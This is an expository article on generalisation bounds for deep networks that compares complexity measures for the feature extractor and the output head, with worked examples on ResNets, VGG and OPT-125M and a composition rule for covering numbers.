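# Separate complexity measures for the feature extractor and the output head in generalisation bounds for deep networks

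## Background: generalisation bounds and the two parts of a network

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model can perform on new data than on its training data. Such bounds are desirable for deep networks but hard to prove. A typical deep network has many more adjustable weights than training examples, so it could memorise the training data, yet such networks usually do well on new examples. Most bounds use one complexity measure for the whole network. Others use separate measures for the feature extractor, the large part that turns an input into a list of features, and the output head, the small part that turns those features into a prediction.

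### Losses, the gap and a running example

Let $f$ be a classifier that maps an image $x$ to one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The loss $\ell(f(x),y)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the error on an image whose true label is $y$. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The training sample $S$ consists of $n$ independent labelled images $(x_i,y_i)$ from an unknown distribution $D$. The training loss and the expected loss are

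$$\hat L(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad L(f)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\ell(f(x),y),$$

and the generalisation gap is $L(f)-\hat L(f)$. Anyone can compute $\hat L$. Nobody can compute $L$, because nobody knows $D$.

The running example is an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on this collection and measured an error of 4.7% on the test images. If its training error was close to zero, as is usual for such networks, the gap was a little under five percentage points. A test set already gives a good estimate of the expected loss, but a bound is useful because the terms on its right-hand side are properties of the network that keep the gap small, and a training method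 might aim at those properties.

The last step of this network is much simpler than the rest. Seventeen layers turn the image into a vector of 512 features, and one linear layer turns the 512 features into ten scores. In symbols,

$$f(x)=h(\varphi(x)),\qquad\text{or}\qquad f=h\circ\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the feature extractor and $h$ is the head. The head has $512\times10$ weights and ten offsets, 5,130 numbers in all; the extractor has about 11 million. The layer at which one divides the network is the cut, and it need not sit just before the final layer.

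### The bound for finitely many models

Suppose that training can only return a model from a finite set $\mathcal F$. The proof starts with a single model $f$ that somebody picked before seeing the data. Its $n$ losses are independent numbers in $[0,1]$ with mean $L(f)$, and the question is how often their average falls short of that mean by $\varepsilon$ or more. For any $t>0$, Markov's inequality applied to an exponential gives

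$$P\big(L(f)-\hat L(f)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le e^{-nt\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E\,e^{nt(L(f)-\hat L(f))}\le e^{nt^2/8-nt\varepsilon}.$$

The second step uses Hoeffding's inequality for bounded variables. Setting $t=4\varepsilon$ minimises the right-hand side, which becomes $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Alquier (2021) presents the derivation in this form in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*.

However, a learning algorithm picks $f$ after seeing the data, so the argument no longer applies. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, gives an example. Suppose there are $2n$ students, the task is to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day, and all $2^{2n}$ possible rules are available. After $n$ observations, some rule fits the observed data perfectly. At least half of the students are still unseen, and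 the rule does no better than chance on them, so its expected error is at least 1/4 while its training error is zero.

The remedy is to ask that no model in $\mathcal F$ has a misleading training loss. The probability that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

$$P\big(\exists f\in\mathcal F:\;L(f)-\hat L(f)\ge\varepsilon\big)\le|\mathcal F|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

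Set the right-hand side equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in\mathcal F$ satisfies

$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Because the statement holds for all models at once, it holds for whichever one training returns. With $n=50{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.55 percentage points for one model, 1.0 for a thousand and 1.3 for a million. The bound grows slowly with the number of models, as long as that number is finite.

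The term $\ln|\mathcal F|$ is the simplest complexity measure, meaning a number that depends on the model or its class and controls the size of the gap. Most of the measures below replace it when $\mathcal F$ is infinite or when counting its members is too crude. A bound charges a part of the network if it contains a term that grows with that part's complexity.

Counting is too crude for the running example. A computer stores each weight in 32 bits, so the set of possible networks is finite, with about $2^{32\times 11{,}000{,}000}$ members. The formula then gives a gap of at most 49, which means the error rate is no more than 4,900 percentage points above the training error. This is true but uninformative, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) defines a vacuous bound as one that exceeds the largest possible value of the loss, and this bound is about fifty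 times that value. Göring and colleagues use the word more broadly, applying it also to a bound of 95.5% on CIFAR-10, where blind guessing is wrong 90% of the time. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that bounds that count parameters become informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters, and that modern networks usually have far fewer examples than parameters.

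The same calculation for the head alone, with the extractor held fixed, gives a bound of 1.07 at 32 bits per number, which is only just vacuous. Rounding each number to 8 bits lowers it to 0.53. The same rounding lowers the bound for the whole network from 49 to 25, which is still vacuous.

One refinement of the finite bound needs no new proof idea. Instead of sharing the failure probability equally among the models, give each model $f$ a share $\pi(f)\delta$, where somebody fixes the weights $\pi(f)$ before seeing the data and they sum to at most 1. The union bound goes through as before with $\ln(1/\pi(f))$ in place of $\ln|\mathcal F|$. A code that spells out each model in $b(f)$ bits, with no codeword the beginning of another, supplies such weights through $\pi(f)=2^{-b(f)}$, and the bound becomes

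$$L(f)-\hat L(f)\le\sqrt{\frac{b(f)\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The number $b(f)$ is the description length of the model, and it must be very small to give a useful guarantee. With 50,000 examples, a guarantee of ten percentage points allows about 1,440 bits (180 bytes), which is less than a third of a bit for each number in the head.

### The other complexity measures

**Rademacher complexity.** For a class $\mathcal F$ of real-valued functions, let $s_1,\dots,s_n$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity is

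$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_s\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i f(x_i),$$

the average success of the class at matching pure noise on the actual sample. For the two constant functions $+1$ and $-1$ it is 0.5 when $n=2$ and about 0.08 when $n=100$; a class that can match every pattern of signs has complexity 1, whatever $n$ is. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most $2\mathfrak R_S+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, where $\mathfrak R_S$ is the complexity of the class after the loss has acted on its outputs. This does not rescue the unrestricted deep network. Zhao recalls the well-known experiments in which standard networks fitted randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, which pushes the complexity towards its maximum. Something has to narrow the class first, and norms and margins are the usual means.

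**Covering numbers.** The covering number $\mathcal N(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)$ is the size of the smallest set of functions that has a member within distance $\varepsilon$ of every $f\in\mathcal F$. Five points cover the interval from 0 to 1 at distance 0.1, and $5^d$ points cover the $d$-dimensional unit cube if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The logarithm of $5^d$ is about 8,260 for $d=5{,}130$ and about 17.7 million for $d=11$ million. A cover reduces an infinite class to a finite one, so the bound for finite classes applies to the cover, with $\ln\mathcal N$ in place of $\ln|\mathcal F|$ and a small multiple of $\varepsilon$ added for the approximation. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, cover the outputs of a network on the training sample one layer at a time and then convert the result into a bound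 on the Rademacher complexity.

**Matrix norms.** Three norms of a weight matrix $W$ recur. The spectral norm is the largest stretch, the Frobenius norm is the root of the sum of squared entries, and the (2,1) norm adds up the lengths of the columns $W_{:,j}$:

$$\|W\|_2=\sup_{v\ne0}\frac{\|Wv\|}{\|v\|},\qquad \|W\|_F=\Big(\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2},\qquad \|W\|_{2,1}=\sum_j\|W_{:,j}\|.$$

A diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 4 has spectral norm 4, Frobenius norm 5 and (2,1) norm 7. The differences grow with dimension. The $512\times512$ identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, has spectral norm 1, Frobenius norm 22.6 and (2,1) norm 512, so the choice of norm can decide whether a bound is vacuous.

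**Lipschitz constants.** The Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(g)=\sup_{x\ne x'}\frac{\|g(x)-g(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix. For the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the constant is 1. A composition satisfies $\mathrm{Lip}(h\circ\varphi)\le\mathrm{Lip}(h)\,\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)$, and applying this rule layer by layer bounds the network's constant by a product of spectral norms. A plain stack of 18 layers that each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1.5 could stretch them by a factor of at most about 1,480. The product can greatly overestimate the true constant. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and deletes the second, and the next deletes the first and doubles the second, together they send every input to zero, but the product is 4. Lipschitz constants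 enter generalisation bounds mainly through the contraction lemma, which states that applying a fixed scalar function with Lipschitz constant $\mu$ to every function in a class multiplies the Rademacher complexity of the class by at most $\mu$. *On Rademacher Complexity-based Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning* (Truong, 2022) extends the lemma to layers with many outputs.

**Margins.** The margin of $f$ on an image $x$ with label $y$ is

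$$m(f,x,y)=f(x)_y-\max_{j\ne y}f(x)_j.$$

If a network scores a picture of a truck 5.0 for "truck" and 3.2 for the runner-up "car", the picture's margin is 1.8. Margin bounds replace the count of training errors with a stricter loss, which is 1 for margins below zero, falls linearly as the margin grows, and is 0 above a threshold $\gamma$. With $\gamma=2$, the truck's loss is 0.1. A larger $\gamma$ makes the loss stricter but shrinks the complexity term, which is proportional to $1/\gamma$. Raw margins mean little on their own, because doubling every number in the head doubles every margin without changing any prediction. For this reason, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) argues that a valid bound must divide margins by the size of the weights. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 once with true labels and once with random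 labels. The two networks had similar raw margins, but after division by a product of spectral norms and a correction factor, the margins of the network trained on random labels were visibly smaller.

**Sharpness.** Write $w$ for the list of all weights. Sharpness at radius $\rho$ is the worst rise in training loss within that distance,

$$\max_{\|u\|\le\rho}\hat L(w+u)-\hat L(w),$$

and a common variant takes the average over Gaussian noise $u$ instead of the maximum. For a loss of the form $aw^2/2$ in one weight, at its minimum and with $\rho=0.1$, sharpness is 0.01 when $a=2$ and 0.5 when $a=100$. Göring and colleagues ran a related test on a ResNet-18, with accuracy in place of training loss. Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 in the weights brought the accuracy down to 67%, but a classifier that looked up the nearest neighbours of an image in feature space still reached 84%. They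 conclude that the linear head is the more fragile component. The comparison is suggestive rather than clean, since it changes the rule that reads the features instead of confining the noise to one part.

**PAC-Bayes bounds.** Here training returns a probability distribution $Q$ over weights, and each prediction uses a fresh draw from $Q$. Before seeing the data, one fixes a reference distribution $P$. The complexity measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them,

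$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)},$$

and with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$ at once,

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}L(w)\le\mathbb E_{w\sim Q}\hat L(w)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Alquier presents this as the union bound extended to infinite sets. If $\mathcal F$ is finite, $P$ is uniform on it and $Q$ puts all its mass on one model, the divergence is exactly $\ln|\mathcal F|$, the same term as in the union bound. If $P$ and $Q$ are Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every weight and with centres $w_0$ and $w$, the divergence is $\|w-w_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=0.1$, moving the weights a distance of 5 gives a divergence of 1,250, which for 50,000 examples bounds the gap by 11 percentage points; a distance of 50 makes the bound vacuous. A larger $\sigma$ reduces the divergence but raises the noisy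 training loss unless the minimum is flat, which links these bounds to sharpness. Such bounds can be tight on easy data. Göring and colleagues list a certified error bound of about 2.3% for a randomised network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, against a test error of about 1.4%.

### What one figure for the whole network hides

In the running example, the extractor has some 2,000 times as many weights as the head, so any measure that grows with size mostly reflects the extractor. The same problem arises in *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026), which compares two alternative heads for a language model by their VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. On fixed features, the linear head's VC dimension is more than 400 times that of the other head. When the body of the model also adapts, its millions of trainable weights dominate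 the joint VC dimension and hide the difference between the heads.

A network's size may also be the wrong measure of its complexity. In the finite bound, $|\mathcal F|$ counts only the models that training on the sample could produce. Suppose the extractor comes from other data and stays frozen. The class is then $\mathcal F_\varphi=\{h\circ\varphi:h\in\mathcal H\}$, where $\mathcal H$ is the set of possible heads, and the extractor adds nothing to the complexity, however many weights it has. Likewise, the squared distance $\|w-w_0\|^2$ in the PAC-Bayes bound is the sum of one term for the extractor's weights and one for the head's, and freezing the extractor sets its term to zero. *Feature-Space Planes Searcher* (2025) uses this to argue for adapting only the head to a new task, provided that the fit to the training data stays about as good.

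That proviso carries a lot of weight, because a frozen extractor can be free of charge and useless. Göring and colleagues compared frozen extractors on CIFAR-10, with a nearest-neighbour rule in place of a trained head and errors counted on held-out images:

| Frozen extractor | Parameters | Error | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random weights | 11.7 million | 63.3% | 65.8% |
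| ResNet-18, pretrained | 11.7 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| DINOv2-L/14, pretrained | 304 million | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The bound is within 2.5 points of the measured error in every row. The rows differ in the quality of the features, which cannot be inferred from the number of parameters or the size of the gap.

Most networks, including the ResNet-18 of the running example, learn the extractor and the head from the same sample, so the choice of extractor also adds to the complexity. *Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations* (Mohammadigohari and Mücke, 2026) shows how much an analysis can miss by ignoring this. In a simplified version of its construction, each extractor outputs 1 on some half of the training images and 0 on the other half, and the head multiplies this single feature by a number between $-1$ and $1$. For any one such extractor, fixed in advance, the Rademacher complexity with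 50,000 images is at most 0.0032. If the extractor is also learned from the sample, the complexity rises to 0.5, because at least half of the images always share the same random sign, and some extractor outputs 1 only on images with that sign. More data does not reduce it. A bound for a network that learns both parts together must therefore cover every extractor that training could have returned, even when the head only multiplies by one number.

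## Where the network is cut and how unequal the parts are

Measuring the complexity of the extractor and the head separately is useful only if the two differ, and the usual assumption is that the head is far simpler. Gholami and Seferoglu (2024), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Communication Efficient Federated Learning*, assert this for every complexity measure and use it to design a training method for data spread over many devices. They also admit that the two complexities are hard to determine. The number of weights in each part, however, is easy to check.

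### Weights in each part

ResNet-20, a small network for CIFAR-10, ends in 64 features and ten classes, so its linear head has 640 weights and ten offsets, 650 numbers in all. The whole network has about 270,000, according to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the design. Other networks and other cuts give very different proportions:

| Network | Cut | Extractor | Head | Head's share |
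|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | before the last layer | 269,000 | 650 | 0.24% |
| ResNet-20 | after layer 16 of 20 | 158,000 | 112,000 | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | before the last layer | 23.5 million | 2.05 million | 8.0% |
| VGG-16 | before the last layer | 134.3 million | 4.1 million | 3.0% |
| VGG-16 | before the three dense layers | 14.7 million | 123.6 million | 89% |
| OPT-125M | before the output matrix | 86.6 million | 38.6 million | 31% |
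| OPT-125M | after layer 10 of 12 | 72.5 million | 52.8 million | 42% |

The head's share of the parameters depends partly on the number of classes. ResNet-50 sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes using 2,048 features, so its head has 2,049,000 of the 25,557,032 parameters listed on PyTorch's *resnet50* page. With ten classes, the same extractor would need a head of only 20,490 parameters. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) reports a ResNet-14 with 172,506 parameters for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 178,356 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. Each extra class adds 65 parameters (64 weights and an offset), which raises the head's share from 0.4% to 3.6%.

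VGG-16, a convolutional network introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), ends with three dense layers, in which every input is connected to every output. The first takes the 25,088 numbers that the convolutional layers produce and has 4,096 outputs, which gives it 102.8 million parameters (*Deep Learning for Visual Recognition*, 2016). The last has 4,097,000 parameters (*Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures*, 2017). The size of VGG-16's head therefore depends heavily on whether the first two dense layers are counted as part of the feature extractor. Residual networks avoid the large first layer by averaging each feature over all positions in the image before passing it to the head.

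In a language model, the "classes" are the entries of the vocabulary. OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, has 50,272 entries and 768 features, so its output matrix has 38.6 million weights, nearly a third of the model. The same matrix also serves as the input embedding, which turns each word or word fragment into a vector at the start of the network. Including the matrix in both parts would count its weights twice. Because the matrix is shared, freezing the extractor also freezes the head, and a bound that lets the two vary independently covers many models that training could never produce.

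Gholami and Seferoglu cut OPT-125M after its tenth layer, which leaves about 42% of the weights in the head. They also tried several cuts of ResNet-20. The cut after layer 16 gave the highest average accuracy, though by small margins, and left 41% of the weights in the head. The head they call "far simpler" is therefore a little smaller than the extractor when measured by number of weights.

A theorist can choose where to cut the network, because a bound for $h\circ\varphi$ holds wherever the composition is valid. In a residual network, a clean cut must fall between blocks, since shortcut connections carry a block's input past the layers inside it. Trying many cuts and keeping the best bound loosens the guarantee only slightly. For 20 cuts, the union bound replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ with $\ln(20/\delta)$ in the finite bound. With a single model and 50,000 examples, this raises the bound from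 0.55 to 0.77 percentage points, and the change is negligible when the complexity term is large.

### One function, many norms

Fixing the cut determines the counts for each part, but not the norms, Lipschitz constants or sharpness, because different weights can give the same function. The ReLU satisfies $\max(0,cz)=c\max(0,z)$ for every $c>0$, so multiplying the weights and offsets of the extractor's last layer by 100 makes the features 100 times larger. Dividing the head's weights by 100 and leaving its offsets unchanged then keeps every prediction the same.

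We can see what happens to the measures in a network with two weights. Let $\varphi(x)=\max(0,ux)$ and $h(z)=vz$, with $u=2$ and $v=3$, and suppose the training set is the single example $x=1$ with target 6. The loss $(uv-6)^2/2$ is then zero. Curvature here means the second derivative of the loss with respect to one weight, which determines sharpness at small radii.

| Quantity | Before | After |
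|---|---|---|
| Extractor's norm and Lipschitz constant, $u$ | 2 | 200 |
| Head's norm and Lipschitz constant, $v$ | 3 | 0.03 |
| Curvature in the extractor's weight, $v^2$ | 9 | 0.0009 |
| Curvature in the head's weight, $u^2$ | 4 | 40,000 |
| Product of the Lipschitz constants | 6 | 6 |
| Extractor's Lipschitz constant divided by feature size | 1 | 1 |
| Head's Lipschitz constant times feature size | 6 | 6 |

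Before the change the head has the larger norm; afterwards the extractor's is more than 6,000 times larger. The order of the curvatures also reverses, with the loss at first more sensitive to the extractor's weight and afterwards far more sensitive to the head's. In a PAC-Bayes bound with a reference distribution centred at zero and $\sigma=0.1$, the divergence rises from 650 to 2 million, which would make the bound vacuous even with 50,000 examples.

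The argument comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, who directed it against the idea that flat minima explain generalisation. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the weights of two successive layers, and let $\nabla^2L$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Differentiating the identity $L(\theta_1,\theta_2)=L(\alpha\theta_1,\alpha^{-1}\theta_2)$ twice gives

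$$\nabla^2L(\alpha\theta_1,\alpha^{-1}\theta_2)=D\,\nabla^2L(\theta_1,\theta_2)\,D,\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha^{-1}I&0\\0&\alpha I\end{pmatrix}.$$

With $\alpha=100$, all curvatures within the first layer fall by a factor of 10,000 and those within the second rise by the same factor. So any minimum with some curvature has equivalents that are arbitrarily sharp.

Sharpness at a fixed radius fails too. If $\alpha$ is small enough that the norm of the first layer equals the radius, a permitted perturbation can set that layer to zero. The output is then constant, so the loss can rise at least to that of the best constant prediction. For ten equally common classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, that loss is $\ln 10\approx2.3$.

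The problem can affect many directions at once. In a network with $K$ layers, Dinh and colleagues divide the weights of every layer except the smallest by $\beta$ and multiply the smallest layer's weights by $\beta^{K-1}$. If the smallest layer has $n_{\min}$ weights, this can make all but $n_{\min}$ of the curved directions arbitrarily sharp. When that layer is a head with only a few hundred weights, the rescaling can make almost the whole extractor look sharp.

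However, the argument relies on weights that training may never produce. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, removes much of the freedom to rescale. In the small example, all pairs with $uv=6$ give the same function on positive inputs, and the penalty $u^2+v^2$ is smallest when both weights are $\sqrt6\approx2.45$. The same holds for whole layers without offsets: at a minimum of the penalised loss, the Frobenius norms of the head and of the extractor's last layer must be equal, since otherwise rescaling could lower the penalty without changing the function. This may help to explain why Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, found that the plain parameter norm can be informative about generalisation among networks trained with weight decay, even though rescaling changes it. But equal norms also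 count against the premise, because by this measure a head with 650 weights is exactly as complex as the layer before it.

Some measures are unchanged by rescaling. Besides the product of spectral norms, Cheng and colleagues list the path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and combines the squares of these products, and a form of sharpness that perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) constructs another such sharpness measure for a single layer. A product doesn't divide the complexity between the parts, since factors of 2 and 3 give the same result as factors of 200 and 0.03.

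Measuring relative to the size of the features does divide it. Let $R$ be the typical length of $\varphi(x)$ on the training sample. When the features grow by a factor $c$, so do $R$ and $\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)$, while $\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ shrinks by the same factor. Hence

$$\frac{\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)}{R}\qquad\text{and}\qquad R\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$$

both stay fixed, and their product is the product of the two Lipschitz constants. A claim that one part has a larger norm or Lipschitz constant than the other needs some such convention before it means anything.

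Even then, rescaling is only one way of changing the weights without changing the function. *Flat oceans* (2026) examined ReLU networks with layers of 64 units and found another family of such changes, along straight lines instead of curves. Together with rescaling, these account for most of the directions in which small changes of the weights have no first-order effect on the output. Normalisation allows still more. If a layer divides a weight vector by its length and then applies a separate scale, as in weight normalisation, the vector's original length has no effect. Dinh and colleagues show that every minimum then has equivalents that are arbitrarily flat and others arbitrarily sharp.

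### Where feature extraction ends in a trained classifier

The cuts so far were chosen for convenience. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, looked for a cut that training creates. They trained three types of image classifier and then attached a linear probe to each layer, meaning a new linear head trained on that layer's output while the network stays fixed. If a probe at an early layer is almost as accurate as the full network, the remaining layers, which they called the tunnel, add little for this task. The table gives the layer at which the probe first reached 95% or 98% of the full network's accuracy. CINIC-10 is a larger collection with ten classes.

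| Network | Layers | Images | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CINIC-10 | 7 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

In VGG-19 the boundary is clear. The first seven layers have about 1.7 million weights in the standard design, and the other convolutional layers have about 18 million. Cutting at the start of the tunnel therefore puts about nine tenths of the weights on the head's side, the reverse of the usual proportions, although a single linear layer could do nearly the same job. In ResNet-34 the boundary is much less clear. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 95% to 98% moves it by nine layers.

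Adding layers to the dense network lengthened only the tunnel, which always began at the fourth layer. Adding classes lengthened the extractor, but adding images didn't. Within the tunnel of VGG-19, the number of directions in which the features varied appreciably fell to about the number of classes. Features of images in the same class moved closer together, and those of different classes moved apart.

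Masarczyk and colleagues tested whether the tunnel learns anything specific to its task. They trained a VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, saving the extractor and the tunnel after each stage. On the first task, the first extractor reached 92.0% accuracy with its own tunnel and 92.5% with the later one, while the later extractor reached only about 51% with either tunnel. Accuracy on that task therefore depended on the extractor and hardly at all on the tunnel, which fits the idea that the later layers do something generic.

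But a generic function can have a large complexity measure. Weights in the tunnel changed little during training, but resetting them to their initial values badly damaged accuracy. The published figure for the change is an average per weight, whereas a PAC-Bayes bound depends on the total squared distance, summed over all of those 18 million weights. The experiments cover only supervised image classification, so they are weak evidence about models trained in other ways.

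### Which layers of a language model give the best features

For language models, researchers have mostly compared layers on tasks other than the one the model learned. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer's output as a feature vector on 32 text tasks, including classification, clustering and reranking. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next word from the preceding ones; BERT, which fills in masked words using the text on both sides; and Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage was 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

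Comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer somewhat favours the intermediate layers, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be high by chance. This could explain part of a two-point advantage but hardly one of sixteen points. Later studies report similar patterns. *Where meaning lives* (2026) used linear probes to predict psychological properties of words from the features of several models and found that the last layer was rarely the best. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained classifiers on the internal signals of each layer and found that accuracy usually peaked in the middle layers, although a hybrid model and a heavily compressed one behaved differently. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies that compared models' features with brain activity, and many of those models also matched it best at intermediate layers.

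Skean and colleagues attribute the pattern to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each piece of its input from the earlier pieces. Their comparison of image models supports this. Accuracy rose through to the last layers in four models trained by other methods, but peaked at an intermediate layer in AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence. In Pythia, the features in the middle layers were also concentrated in fewer directions than those in earlier and later layers. But autoregression can't be the whole explanation, because BERT isn't autoregressive and showed little of this compression, yet its intermediate layers still beat its last one. Another likely cause is that the last layers specialise in whatever task the model is trained on and make other information harder to read. *Where meaning lives* stresses that a linear probe detects only information that is easy to extract,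 so a poor score at the last layer doesn't mean that the information is gone.

These results matter when somebody freezes a pretrained model and trains a new head for another task. Where the network is cut then affects the training loss as well as the complexity term, and cutting at the last layer is often a poor choice. The results don't show that a language model can predict the next word without its last layers, and next-word prediction is what a bound on the model's own loss would concern.

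The best features may also come from several layers at once. Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, select layers one at a time. Their method first fits a linear map $W$ from each layer's features $X$ to the labels $Y$ by minimising

$$\|XW-Y\|_F^2+\lambda\|W\|_F^2,$$

and keeps the layer with the best score, which combines the error with a preference for features spread evenly over many directions. It then removes from the other layers whatever the chosen one already explains and looks for the layer that best predicts the remaining error. Across text and image models, Batra and colleagues report that the selected combinations consistently outperformed standard choices such as the last layer. The rescaling problem returns in the penalty: if one layer's features are 100 times larger, the same predictions need a $W$ that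 is 100 times smaller and a penalty that is 10,000 times smaller. A fair comparison must first put the layers on a common scale.

A head that reads several layers is also larger. For a frozen model with twelve layers of 768 features and a task with ten classes, reading three layers takes 23,040 weights instead of 7,680. There are 220 ways to choose the three layers, so the choice adds only $\ln220\approx5.4$ to the complexity term in the finite bound, while the extra weights, at 8 bits each, add about 85,000.

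## How the complexities of the two parts combine in one bound

In the last example, the complexity of choosing three layers and the complexity of the weights added up, because any choice of layers can go with any choice of weights. The complexities of extractors and heads add in the same way. If $\Phi$ is a finite set of extractors and $\mathcal H$ a finite set of heads, they form at most $|\Phi|\,|\mathcal H|$ networks, so the complexity term of the finite bound is at most $\ln|\Phi|+\ln|\mathcal H|$. For infinite classes, the sum needs a correction that depends on how much small errors in the features change the head's output.

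### The composition rule

Take two networks, $h\circ\varphi$ and $h'\circ\varphi'$, whose heads have a single output, and compare them on the same input. The proof inserts a hybrid that joins the first head to the second extractor. By the triangle inequality,

$$|h(\varphi(x))-h'(\varphi'(x))|\le|h(\varphi(x))-h(\varphi'(x))|+|h(\varphi'(x))-h'(\varphi'(x))|.$$

The first difference on the right applies one head to two sets of features. If every head in $\mathcal H$ is $L_h$-Lipschitz, this difference is at most $L_h\|\varphi(x)-\varphi'(x)\|$. The second difference applies two heads to the same features.

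A cover of the whole class follows in two stages. First choose a cover of the extractors at distance $\varepsilon_1$ on the sample. Then, for each extractor $\varphi'$ in that cover, choose a cover of the heads at distance $\varepsilon_2$ on the features that $\varphi'$ produces. Every network $h\circ\varphi$ has some $\varphi'$ within $\varepsilon_1$ of its extractor, and some $h'$ within $\varepsilon_2$ of its head on the features of $\varphi'$. The pair is therefore within $L_h\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ of the network. Counting the pairs gives

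$$\ln\mathcal N(\mathcal H\circ\Phi,\;L_h\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2)\;\le\;\ln\mathcal N(\Phi,\varepsilon_1)+\max_{\varphi'}\,\ln\mathcal N(\mathcal H_{\varphi'},\varepsilon_2),$$

where $\mathcal H_{\varphi'}$ is the class of heads acting on the features of $\varphi'$. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, prove the rule in this way, with the root-mean-square distance over the sample.

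The head's Lipschitz constant thus appears in the extractor's term. If $L_h=5$ and the output must be accurate to 0.1, we can allow an error of 0.05 for the heads and 0.05 for the extractors, so the features must be accurate to $0.05/5=0.01$. The logarithm of a covering number typically grows like $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for a class with $d$ weights, so doubling $L_h$ adds about $0.69\,d$, or 186,000 for the 269,000 weights of ResNet-20's extractor. Scaling up the features and scaling down the head to compensate does not change this term, because the error allowed in the features grows by the same factor as the features themselves.

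The rule needs only a covering number for each part, and these can come from different methods. For example, matrix norms can bound the extractor's covering number, and a count of weights can bound the head's. Both calculations must use the same distance between feature vectors, and the head's cover must work for the features of any extractor in the class. For a linear head with $k$ weights, a weight vector of length at most $L_h$ and input features of length at most $R$, a cover with $(1+2L_hR/\varepsilon_2)^k$ members is enough. With $k=64$, $L_hR=10$ and $\varepsilon_2=0.05$, the natural logarithm of this size is about 384. The extractors affect this figure only through $R$.

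### An extractor fixed in advance

For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and 32 bits per parameter, the finite-class bound on the generalisation gap is 0.38 if we count only the 650 parameters in the output head, and 7.7 if we count all 270,000 in the network.

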